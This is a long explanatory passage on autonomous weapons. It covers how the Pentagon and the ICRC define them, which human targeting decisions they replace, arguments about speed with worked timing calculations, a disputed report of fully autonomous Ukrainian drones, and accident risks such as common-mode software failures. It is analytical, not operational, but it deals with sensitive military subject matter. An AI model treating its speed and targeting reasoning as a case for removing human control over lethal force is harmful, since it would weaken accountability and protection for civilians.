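# Autonomous Weapons: Faster Decisions Against the Risks of Accident, Proliferation and Failed Command

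## What is an autonomous weapon, and which human decisions does it replace?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It may be a drone, a missile, a gun on a warship or an unmanned boat. An ordinary military drone is unmanned but not autonomous, because a soldier flies it remotely and chooses its targets, rather than leaving that choice to software.

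Weapons that pass this test are older than the current wave of AI. From the early 1990s, Israel had the Harpy, a drone that could detect and destroy enemy radars. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A radar is easy for a machine to select because it emits a distinctive signal. Image-recognition software, which can run on a small quadcopter, has since extended the possible targets to trucks and people. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) without agreeing on binding rules or even a definition. The subject reached a wider public in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

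### The targeting cycle

Militaries divide an attack into a series of steps called the targeting cycle, or kill chain. American doctrine for targets that appear at short notice has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Say a drone's camera picks up a vehicle on a road. Analysts fix its position and work out what it is, while someone keeps the camera on it. A commander decides whether to attack it, and with what. The weapon is fired, and afterwards someone checks whether it hit the right vehicle and whether another strike is needed.

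Much of that is watching and measuring, but people deliberate at four points. One is identification. Somebody has to conclude that the vehicle is an ammunition truck and not a farmer's lorry, usually by combining the video with other knowledge, such as where the vehicle came from, what the radio intercepts suggest, and whether there is a market in the village that day.

Someone must also judge whether the attack would be lawful under international humanitarian law, which sets two main tests. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. A related rule, precaution, requires attackers to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians. Software can plausibly help with distinction where enemy equipment looks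 different from civilian equipment. Proportionality is harder to delegate to software because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the military advantage depends on the commander's plan, which cameras cannot observe.

Then someone authorises the attack. Depending on the risks, this may be the drone's pilot or a general who can consult a lawyer, but it is a particular person, and responsibility for the attack starts with them.

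The decision to abort stays open longest, until the weapon is too close to its target to divert. The law requires an attacker who learns midway that the target is civilian, or that the harm would be excessive, to call off the attack. A person can do this only if they are watching over a working link and have enough time left to act.

An autonomous weapon takes over two human decisions, identifying the particular target and approving the attack. Its software compares sensor data with a stored description of a target, and the weapon attacks if the match is close enough. If nobody can watch the weapon, people also lose the chance to abort the attack. People still judge whether the attack is lawful, at least formally, but they have to do so earlier. Before launch, a commander must judge whether it would be lawful to attack a type of target within a given area and period, and must be right about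 whatever the weapon will encounter there. This may be fairly easy for an empty stretch of sea, but for a town it requires knowing a great deal in advance.

### Where the Pentagon and the Red Cross draw the line

Most commentary classifies weapons by the human's role. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, one "on the loop" can watch and stop attacks, and one "out of the loop" can do neither once the weapon is active. These terms are useful but imprecise. The best-known formal definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09.

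Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets on its own once activated. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a subtype designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. US policy therefore still classes a weapon as autonomous when a human is "on the loop", supervising it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find possible targets, track them, rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon in, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. This is roughly what people mean by a human "in the loop".

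Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla, and it expressly excludes general classes, such as every tank of a given model. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator sends it at a particular group of tanks, but autonomous when the operator sends it to look for tanks. Just Security describes a less clear case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a scout aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A human selected the formation, but nobody has looked at each tank and decided that it was part of that formation. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one.

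The directive also does not require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made this point about the older version, and the 2023 text did not change it. The directive bans no class of autonomous weapon, though most new ones need sign-off from senior officials. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2016 that this wording was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the surroundings. That is a fair reason, but the vagueness also means that nobody can tell from a weapon's design alone whether it complies.

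The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the Geneva Conventions, defined an autonomous weapon in its 2021 position as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches it on, the weapon strikes when its sensor data fits a generalised "target profile", such as the outline and heat of an armoured vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, and may not even know, exactly what the weapon will strike, or when, or where.

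The two definitions usually give the same answer, but they differ over some older weapons. The directive excludes mines by name, whereas under the ICRC's wording a landmine seems to be a crude autonomous weapon whose target profile is a weight on a plate. They can also differ over homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. The directive counts these as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. A strict reader of the ICRC's wording could answer that the seeker still makes the final match and the crew is only predicting what it will find. So when a government claims to have no autonomous weapons and a campaign group counts dozens, both may well be describing the same weapons.

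The American wording may change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

### Software that only recommends

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a human to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. Maven, the US military's targeting software, is the best-known example. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so this software can fall outside the rules that govern a drone, even if it proposes a hundred targets in a morning.

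Software that proposes targets can also reduce the time people have to deliberate. In a hypothetical but plausible case, software proposes 200 targets in an hour and one officer must approve or reject each, which leaves eighteen seconds per target. The officer is in the loop by any definition, but the software has already identified the targets and gives the officer only a conclusion, perhaps with a confidence score. Previously, analysts would have argued over the evidence for days, and in that time somebody might have remembered that the building had changed hands. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics raised this worry about AI targeting at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

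Some analysts conclude that the current definition is too narrow. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and rewriting the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to match. Just Security sees a similar challenge to the definition in what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI programs would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions alongside human staff. It is unclear how the directive would classify these programs. A wider definition would still need a limit, because weather forecasts and maps also shape decisions to attack, and a rule covering everything that informs a strike would be hard to apply. But a rule that covers only the munition will miss cases where a person presses the button after software has made nearly all the choices.

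### Four attacks, step by step

The table runs four kinds of attack through the decisions described above. Its last column rests on a single man's account.

| | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Ship's automatic missile defence | Ten quadcopters, Ukraine, 2024 (as reported) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who identifies the target? | Pilot, on live video | Pilot, before handing over | Software, from radar data | Software on board |
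| Who judges lawfulness? | Pilot and commanders, for this target | Pilot and commanders, for this target | Commander, when switching to automatic | Whoever chose the area, before launch |
| Who authorises? | A person, for each attack | A person, for each attack | A person, once, for all incoming missiles | A person, once, for all ten drones |
| Who can abort? | Pilot, almost until impact | Pilot, until the link drops | Operator, if there is time | Nobody |
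| Human's place | In the loop | In the loop, then absent for the last stretch | On the loop | Out of the loop |

A person makes every decision for a remotely piloted drone, and the weak point is the radio link. If the enemy jams it, the pilot loses the video feed and usually the drone.

Engineers use terminal guidance to counter jamming. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone through the last stretch, with or without a signal. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives on it), worked this way, with a human doing most of the flying and giving up control only for the final dive. The software did a little more in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, but each quadcopter carried software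 that could correct its course after losing the pilot's signal and could recognise and prioritise targets through its camera. Under the directive, weapons like these stay semi-autonomous because a person has picked the target, but that person can no longer abort the strike if, for example, an ambulance pulls up beside the marked truck in the last few seconds.

Warship crews hand over more decisions to their missile defences, and have done so for decades with little protest. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun, can search for, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. A missile that skims the waves may leave the crew a minute or less, which is too little time to discuss each one. The crew therefore decides beforehand that anything on a certain kind of path at a certain speed is a threat, switches the system to automatic and watches. Under the directive, this is fully an autonomous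 weapon, of the operator-supervised kind. The directive exempts it from the senior review, provided that it defends a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack and selects objects, not people. The exemption is easy to understand, because the target is a machine that is already attacking, and few harmless objects fly low and fast straight at a destroyer.

According to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024 and switched them to what he called "Terminator mode". "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. The drones then searched a defined area and attacked what they found there, with no connection to anyone, not even a video feed.

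Matthew Sparkes reported this in *New Scientist* in June 2026, after Kokhanovskyy spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) retell that account. Pilots flew ordinary drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the ten AI-controlled drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Every account describes the mission as a one-off.

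The claim rests on one interview, and no second witness has backed it up. Kokhanovskyy is in a position to know, and he was describing, in front of embassy staff, something his own country's rules forbid, which would be an odd thing to invent. But he also sells drones and wants those rules relaxed. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who moved into drones. Two months later, the researcher Gerald Mako noted in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the Ukrainian government had not confirmed the test and that drones without a data link leave few logs or videos. A later flight over the wreckage can establish that a truck burned and men died, but not what the software took them for or what the other drones did. *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat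 Test*, an entry in the incident database of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calls these the first "confirmed" deaths of their kind, but an AI system wrote the summary and it adds no evidence.

If the account is true, people still chose the area and the moment, and presumably judged that only Russian soldiers would be there. On an emptied front line that judgement may have been sound. But the law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a drone set to hit everything would not spare them. One academic whom *New Scientist* asked for comment said the test must have shown that humans are worth keeping in the loop for effectiveness alone. Two men and a truck is a small result for ten drones. Nobody is known to have repeated the test, but we can only guess whether this is why.

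### What armed forces use in late 2026

Remotely piloted drones and terminal guidance are in everyday use in Ukraine, where machines increasingly hold the front line, as Livingstone (2026) reported in February in *'We don't have infantry'*. Drones that keep flying without a live human link have become fairly common there, according to Mako. Automatic missile defences are old and widespread. Weapons that go out and choose their own targets remain rare, and nearly every reported case is disputed. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly carry out an entire attack without an operator. Some analysts make a similar claim about the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, but its manufacturer denies it.

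There are no known reports of the United States attacking with a fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not said outright that it has none. Some projects under development may be fully autonomous, including Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should have its first working capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Despite the command's name, its mission statement refers to "unmanned capabilities", a term that includes all remotely piloted drones.

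Counting weapons this way has a limit, because the same drone can fall into either category. The American firm Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission under supervision, with an operator "on the loop". According to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator must in practice approve each attack, which puts that human in the loop. The difference lies in a design choice and a procedure. Mako observes that armies write rules for a piece of hardware and expect them to last for its working life, while a software update can change what the hardware does within a week. Kokhanovskyy's new product, a battery of 64 interceptor drones, needs a human only for the last step. Ukrainian officials at the same press event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with industry. A country could therefore move quickly from rare to common use without buying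 anything new.

Advocates and critics disagree about whether autonomous weapons should replace human decisions. Advocates expect faster attacks and defences, and weapons that keep working when jamming cuts the link. Some also expect fewer civilian deaths, arguing that software does not panic or take revenge. Critics expect accidents that are larger or harder to stop, the spread of skilled killing to armed groups that were not capable of it before, and the loss of people who can check a chain of command and, if necessary, refuse its orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds as well. Many on both sides accept automatic guns on warships, but they disagree about how far the same reasoning applies when the target is a person and the weapon is used away from the open sea.

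## Where does removing the human save time, and what is that time worth?

Advocates of autonomous weapons can mean several things by speed. A weapon may react sooner to an attack, or keep operating after jamming has cut its radio link. One operator may be able to run many weapons at once, and a headquarters may get through more targets in a day. All four advantages are real, but some are possible even if a person still approves each attack.

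### Reaction time at sea

The case for removing the human is strongest in missile defence. A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first detect a low target is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. For a radar 25 m above the water and a missile 5 m above it, this is about 30 km. The missile covers that distance in 100 seconds at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, and in 35 seconds at 850 m/s.

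The crew cannot spend all of that time thinking. Suppose that the radar takes 10 seconds to pick the missile out from the clutter of the waves and establish a steady track. An interceptor then needs 3 seconds to leave its launcher, and averages 700 m/s after that. If the crew wants to hit the missile at a distance *r* from the ship, and the missile flies at speed *v*, the time left for a person to identify it and approve the shot is

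(30 km − *r*) / *v* − 10 s − (3 s + *r* / 700 m/s).

These illustrative numbers don't describe any particular ship. A crew would want *r* to be at least about 5 km, because wreckage from a closer hit could still strike the ship. An *r* of 10 km would leave some room for a second try.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from first sighting to impact | 100 s | 35 s |
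| Time to identify and approve, hitting it at 5 km | 63 s | 9 s |
| Time to identify and approve, hitting it at 10 km | 39 s | None |

A trained officer can probably check one track against the known friendly and civilian aircraft and approve the shot in a minute, but probably not in nine seconds. If four of the slower missiles arrive together and one officer takes them in turn, there are only about sixteen seconds for each.

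Navies have long had weapons that can fire without human approval, such as the Phalanx gun. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes a similar automatic mode, called "Auto-Special", in the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships. Some armoured vehicles carry a similar defence against rocket-propelled grenades, which works before the crew knows of the attack. A grenade fired from 150 m away arrives in about half a second, which is too little time for a human to approve the response.

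Better sensors can also give a crew more time. By the same formula, a radar aircraft at 3,000 m would detect the missile from about 235 km. Even at 850 m/s, the missile would take more than four and a half minutes to cover that distance, so the crew could approve each interception. But the aircraft has to be in the air when the missile comes, and many ships sail without one.

None of this applies easily to attack. A drone that has found a parked truck can usually wait half a minute for its operator to answer, if the radio works.

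### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming often breaks the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot. The link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back, and a jammer drowns out the commands by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the jamming gets stronger relative to the commands as the drone approaches the jammer. If the drone is 10 km from its pilot and 200 m from a jammer mounted on the target, and the two transmitters are equally powerful, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 2,500 times as strongly as the pilot's. The link therefore tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot is trying to steer into what may be a moving vehicle.

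Terminal guidance software lets a drone finish its attack without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this raises the drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints, an army needs about seven piloted drones for each hit, or between one and two guided ones. The estimates don't come from a trial in which the same pilots attacked the same targets with and without the software, so the true gain could be a good deal smaller. Even half of it would be worth having, because each failed attack uses up a pilot's time as well as a drone, and Ukraine launches up to 9,000 drones a day, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026).

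But the pilot still chooses the target and gives up control only at the end, for about 16 seconds if the drone covers the final 400 m at 25 m/s. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag.

Jamming is a reason for full autonomy only when the link is likely to fail before anyone has picked a target. A drone sent to look for mobile missile launchers 200 km behind the front could face this problem. No cable reaches that far, the enemy may jam a satellite link, and the launchers will probably have moved since someone last saw them. Unless the drone can select its own target, an attack may be impossible.

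### More weapons for each operator

An operator's attention limits how many drones can fly at once. If each flight lasts *T* minutes and needs *a* minutes of attention, one person can handle at most *T*/*a* drones. A pilot who steers for all twenty minutes of a flight can handle one. If software flies the drone and the person spends one minute checking and approving the target, the limit rises to twenty.

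In practice it will be lower, because targets do not appear at regular intervals. When five drones find targets in the same minute, four have to circle and wait, and some of the targets will escape. Still, most of the saving in people comes from automating the flying. Kokhanovskyy's battery of 64 interceptors, which needs a human only for the last step, is designed to save people in this way. Removing human approval as well becomes attractive when a force wants to launch hundreds of drones at once and has only a handful of operators, which is a realistic prospect for an army as short of soldiers as Ukraine's.

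### Boyd's loop and the share of time that people take

The broader claim that the faster side wins draws heavily on the ideas of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. Boyd described combat as a loop in which each side observes the situation, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. Each action changes the situation, so a side that completes the loop faster can leave its opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists and making more and more mistakes. A 2026 CNN story carried by KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster, gives the common version, that whoever completes the loop fastest has the advantage.

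Acting faster than the enemy is often an advantage, but the size of the advantage depends on what the enemy is doing. Suppose a rocket launcher fires and drives away ten minutes later. Cutting the time needed to arrange an attack from twelve minutes to nine means hitting the launcher instead of an empty field. Cutting it from forty minutes to twenty would gain nothing, and cutting it from nine to three would gain little more. Boyd also stressed orientation, or making sense of the situation, and a force that has misread the situation will only reach the wrong target sooner.

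If an attack cycle lasts *T* and the human decision takes a share *p* of it, removing that decision leaves at least (1 − *p*)*T*, so the cycle becomes faster by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*). Computer scientists call the general version of this limit Amdahl's law. When a commander deliberates for four minutes in a forty-minute cycle, *p* is 0.1 and the cycle becomes at most 1.11 times as fast. The limit rises to 2 times when *p* is 0.5 and 10 times when *p* is 0.9. The real gain is usually smaller, because people often deliberate while other steps are under way, such as an aircraft flying towards the area.

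The formula covers the time taken by a single attack, not the number of attacks a force can make in a day, because several people can approve attacks in parallel. At four minutes each, a thousand approvals a day take about 67 hours of work, or roughly three officers on duty around the clock. A large military can provide them. It may find it harder to supply enough people with the right authority, legal advice and knowledge of the area, but these are problems of staffing and training.

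As software speeds up the other steps, the human decision looks more like the bottleneck, which is awkward for anyone who wants to keep people in the loop. If software cuts the other 36 minutes of that forty-minute cycle to four, the commander's four minutes become half of the total, and removing them would double the speed.

### Where the hours go

For now, most of the delays that armed forces report come from steps other than human decisions. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) examined how the US military plans air operations. The standard process needs 72 hours of lead time to match aircraft, crews and weapons to a day's targets. Individual units hold much of the necessary information in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets that each unit formats differently. Mikolic-Torreira and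 Probasco concluded that getting this data is a bigger obstacle than writing the software. If a commander's decisions took two of the 72 hours (an assumed figure), removing them would shorten the process by about 3 per cent.

Maven, the targeting software, has saved time on this kind of work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems, according to KTVZ. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in 2020, without much success. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that by 2022, 20 people there were doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. Computers and networks also improved over those nineteen years, so Maven is unlikely to account for all of the hundredfold gain.

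The 2026 war with Iran showed what such a system can do at scale. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and more than 2,000 within the first week. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, called it nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Stanley said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to send 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The United States had not made precision strikes at this rate in its modern history, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* from RUSI, a London defence institute.

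Together, the figures suggest that the pace fell after the first day to about 330 targets a day, most likely because planners had prepared the opening strikes well in advance. If so, the first-day total depended on the stock of prepared targets and the number of aircraft and missiles available, as well as on how quickly Maven could turn a new detection into an attack. One commentator told CBS News that traditional arms makers had supplied 98 per cent of the weapons, and that the military could have fought without AI, though this would have been "less desirable". Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same force would have hit without the software.

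More important for autonomous weapons, American officials and former commanders say that people approved these strikes. General Joseph Votel, who ran the same command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff used to leave a lot of information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts to read it. By this account, AI saved time mainly in reading and sorting information. Whether the people approving so many strikes could catch errors is a separate question, and the strike that hit a school in Minab makes it urgent.

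Faster targeting can also shift the delay to another stage, such as resupply. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that artillery units supported by Maven will soon run out of shells unless the army also resupplies them faster. At that point, removing an approval saves no time, because the guns can't fire until more shells arrive.

### Trials of machine-made plans

In a series of experiments called DASH, the US Air Force has measured how quickly software can plan. In each experiment, AI tools and human staff worked on the same kind of problem, such as how to strike a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons. In the second, in August 2025, the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software therefore produced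 about 400 times as many plans per minute.

Some of the machine's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, said the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Somebody has to find those mistakes, and if an expert needed two minutes to check each of the ten plans, the checking alone would take longer than the human staff had spent writing their three.

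The software did much better in the third experiment, that autumn. In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. People typically took 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were viable. This compares the best tool with typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) likewise reported that "at least one" of the tools beat the humans on both speed and errors, which leaves open how the others did. The simulation also could not fully model weather, the sort of detail the software had mishandled in August, so people had to add its effects by hand. But developers had only two weeks to build the August tools, and AI models have improved a great deal since. Human planners may well lose their edge in accuracy on problems like these.

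A wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 went worse. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team that asked Donovan, a Scale AI planning assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one player objected that "the machine said it was okay". The team nearly lost the game as a result. This was a single game with a model that is now old, and the problems differed from the Air Force's, but the delay was longer than the Air Force's staff had needed to write plans by hand. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph for the US Army, favours systems that show their uncertainty and encourage staff to question them over systems that replace judgement with faster computation.

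All these trials tested software that advised a human commander. They are good evidence that software can shorten planning, but they did not measure what a force would gain by letting software approve attacks.

### When states want speed and when they prefer control

American targeting doctrine is nonetheless moving towards letting AI start more of the steps. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine, which it has not published. Bloomberg reported in June on internal documents it had obtained, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). Under current procedures a human operator starts each action. The revision describes future systems in which AI starts some steps while a person supervises. An official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

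The official's assurance is compatible with the new wording, because software that detects a convoy and sends a drone for a closer look has started an action without approving an attack. But outsiders cannot read the text to check whether it permits more than that. Wondrasek quotes a stated aim to "increase the tempo of operations", alongside a warning against over-reliance on AI output.

Some senior officers are more cautious than others. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US special operations, said he could imagine AI determining what to hit, but that people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend" (Manila Bulletin, *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*, 2026).

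Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, analyzed this choice in a 2019 paper, "When Speed Kills". According to GovAI's summary of his talk, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, autonomous weapons may allow faster operations but may also reduce human control over what happens in battle. Commanders want the speed when they fear that a slower force will lose. But they also want their forces to do what they intended, so they have reason to hold back when they can safely wait or when a malfunction would have very serious consequences. Horowitz also warned that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

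Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. A state has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that the more confident a state is of this, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. A state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes has a stronger motive to automate. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system fits this logic. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack.

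The same reasoning fits the conventional cases fairly well. A warship's crew switches the guns to automatic because they may die if they wait. Ukraine, which is short of soldiers and faces constant jamming, has gone further with autonomy than most countries. The United States chose when to attack Iran and could accept the delay of having people approve strikes.

Horowitz's argument depends on what leaders believe, and they can be wrong about both the enemy and the technology. He notes that people tend to overrate a new technology early on and may underrate it once it has improved, so a frightened state could hand over decisions when the software is least reliable. Leaders may also overestimate the enemy's speed. Ross Coffman, a retired US Army general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran all aim to replace humans in the decision to strike. If American planners believe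 this, they have a reason to stop requiring human approval for their own strikes even if it is false, and both sides would face the resulting risk of escalation.

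## Do autonomous weapons cause more accidents, or worse ones?

Removing the human operator can make attacks on the wrong target less frequent but more damaging. Software does not get tired or frightened, so it may pick the wrong target less often than a gunner. But once a fault appears, the weapon may keep firing until someone notices and stops it or the ammunition runs out.

Paul Scharre, who had earlier helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it. That harm depends on the weapon's warhead, the kind of target, the rate of fire, the ammunition on board, the area the weapon can reach, and the time before someone can step in.

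Scharre compares weapons that could all carry the same radar-seeking sensor. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has already chosen. If a fault made the sensor lock on to friendly radars, the missile could hit one only if it was nearby during those few minutes, and the operator could decline to fire another missile. The Israeli Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, and its crew may be unable to call it back. But the Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so each one can hit only one wrong target. A reusable drone with several missiles and the same fault could hit several. If a person had to approve each shot, they could stop the drone after the first mistaken strike.

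Nothing in this comparison assumes that the autonomous version goes wrong more often. Scharre in fact grants that it may go wrong less often.

### How one fault multiplies

Suppose a fault makes a launcher fire at the wrong targets every 10 seconds. If the crew takes two minutes to notice and stop it, the launcher can fire at the wrong targets up to 120 ÷ 10 = 12 times. A hundred launchers with the same fault, in the same conditions, can do so up to 1,200 times.

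Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault makes many units fail in the same way at the same time. It can be much more dangerous than a set of separate faults, even if the average harm is the same. Suppose each of the hundred launchers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day.

| | Each launcher fails separately | One shared fault affects all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
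| Days with any failure | About 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrong engagements on such a day | Usually up to 12 | Up to 1,200 |
| Long-run average per day | Up to 1.2 | Up to 1.2 |

An army can tolerate one bad launcher every ten days or so, but it might not recover from 1,200 wrong shots in two minutes, especially if the targets were its own aircraft or those of a neutral country. Scharre argues that human crews are much less exposed to this risk because people are "idiosyncratic". One gunner may panic and shoot at a friendly helicopter, but thousands of gunners along a front are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

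The figure of 1,200 is an upper limit. Many launchers carry fewer than twelve missiles, there may not be that many wrong targets within range, and an officer who sees one launcher misfire can order the others to stop if the radio works. Small attack drones are mostly single-use, so each can make only one wrong attack. But two minutes is optimistic for a weapon that nobody can contact, because a drone with no data link will continue until it has used its warhead or its battery.

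### What makes a weapon pick the wrong target

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 lists many possible causes of failure, including coding errors, broken communications, decoys, cyber attacks and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduced the list.

Weapons that use modern image recognition are especially vulnerable to conditions unlike those in which their makers trained and tested them. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that performance can drop sharply outside the training data, sometimes because of differences that a person would think irrelevant. A model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Even if developers train a weapon on many landscapes, testing and adjusting it only in temperate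 Europe can make it perform worse in the tropics, and nobody will discover the problem until the weapon is used there.

Sensors can also give false information to software that is otherwise working. Radars that interfere with each other can show a missile where there is none, as happened in Iraq in 2003. Image-recognition software can also detect objects that aren't there. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which neural networks labelled patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their errors still may not resemble human errors, so a commander cannot easily guess which situations to avoid.

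Enemies will look for such errors. Armies have long used decoys, but a trick that fools one copy of a program will probably fool every other copy until someone changes the software. Enemies can also feed a weapon false data, provoke a reaction they have learned to expect, or hack into the weapon and give it orders.

Ordinary software errors can cause accidents without any enemy action. Scharre gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing can cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower range implies 2,000 to 10,000 errors. These averages are over twenty years old and most errors do no harm, but some have been fatal. In February 1991 a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. An official audit, quoted in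 the AI Incident Database, traced the failure to a calculation that grew less accurate the longer the system ran. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, and a tenth has no exact binary form, so each count was wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error came to 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar was searching the wrong part of the sky. Any battery running the same software for as long would have had the same error.

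Some failures come from a combination of conditions that nobody thought to test. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, the computers on all eight shut down at once as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Earlier tests had not revealed what the software would do there.

### Perrow's normal accidents

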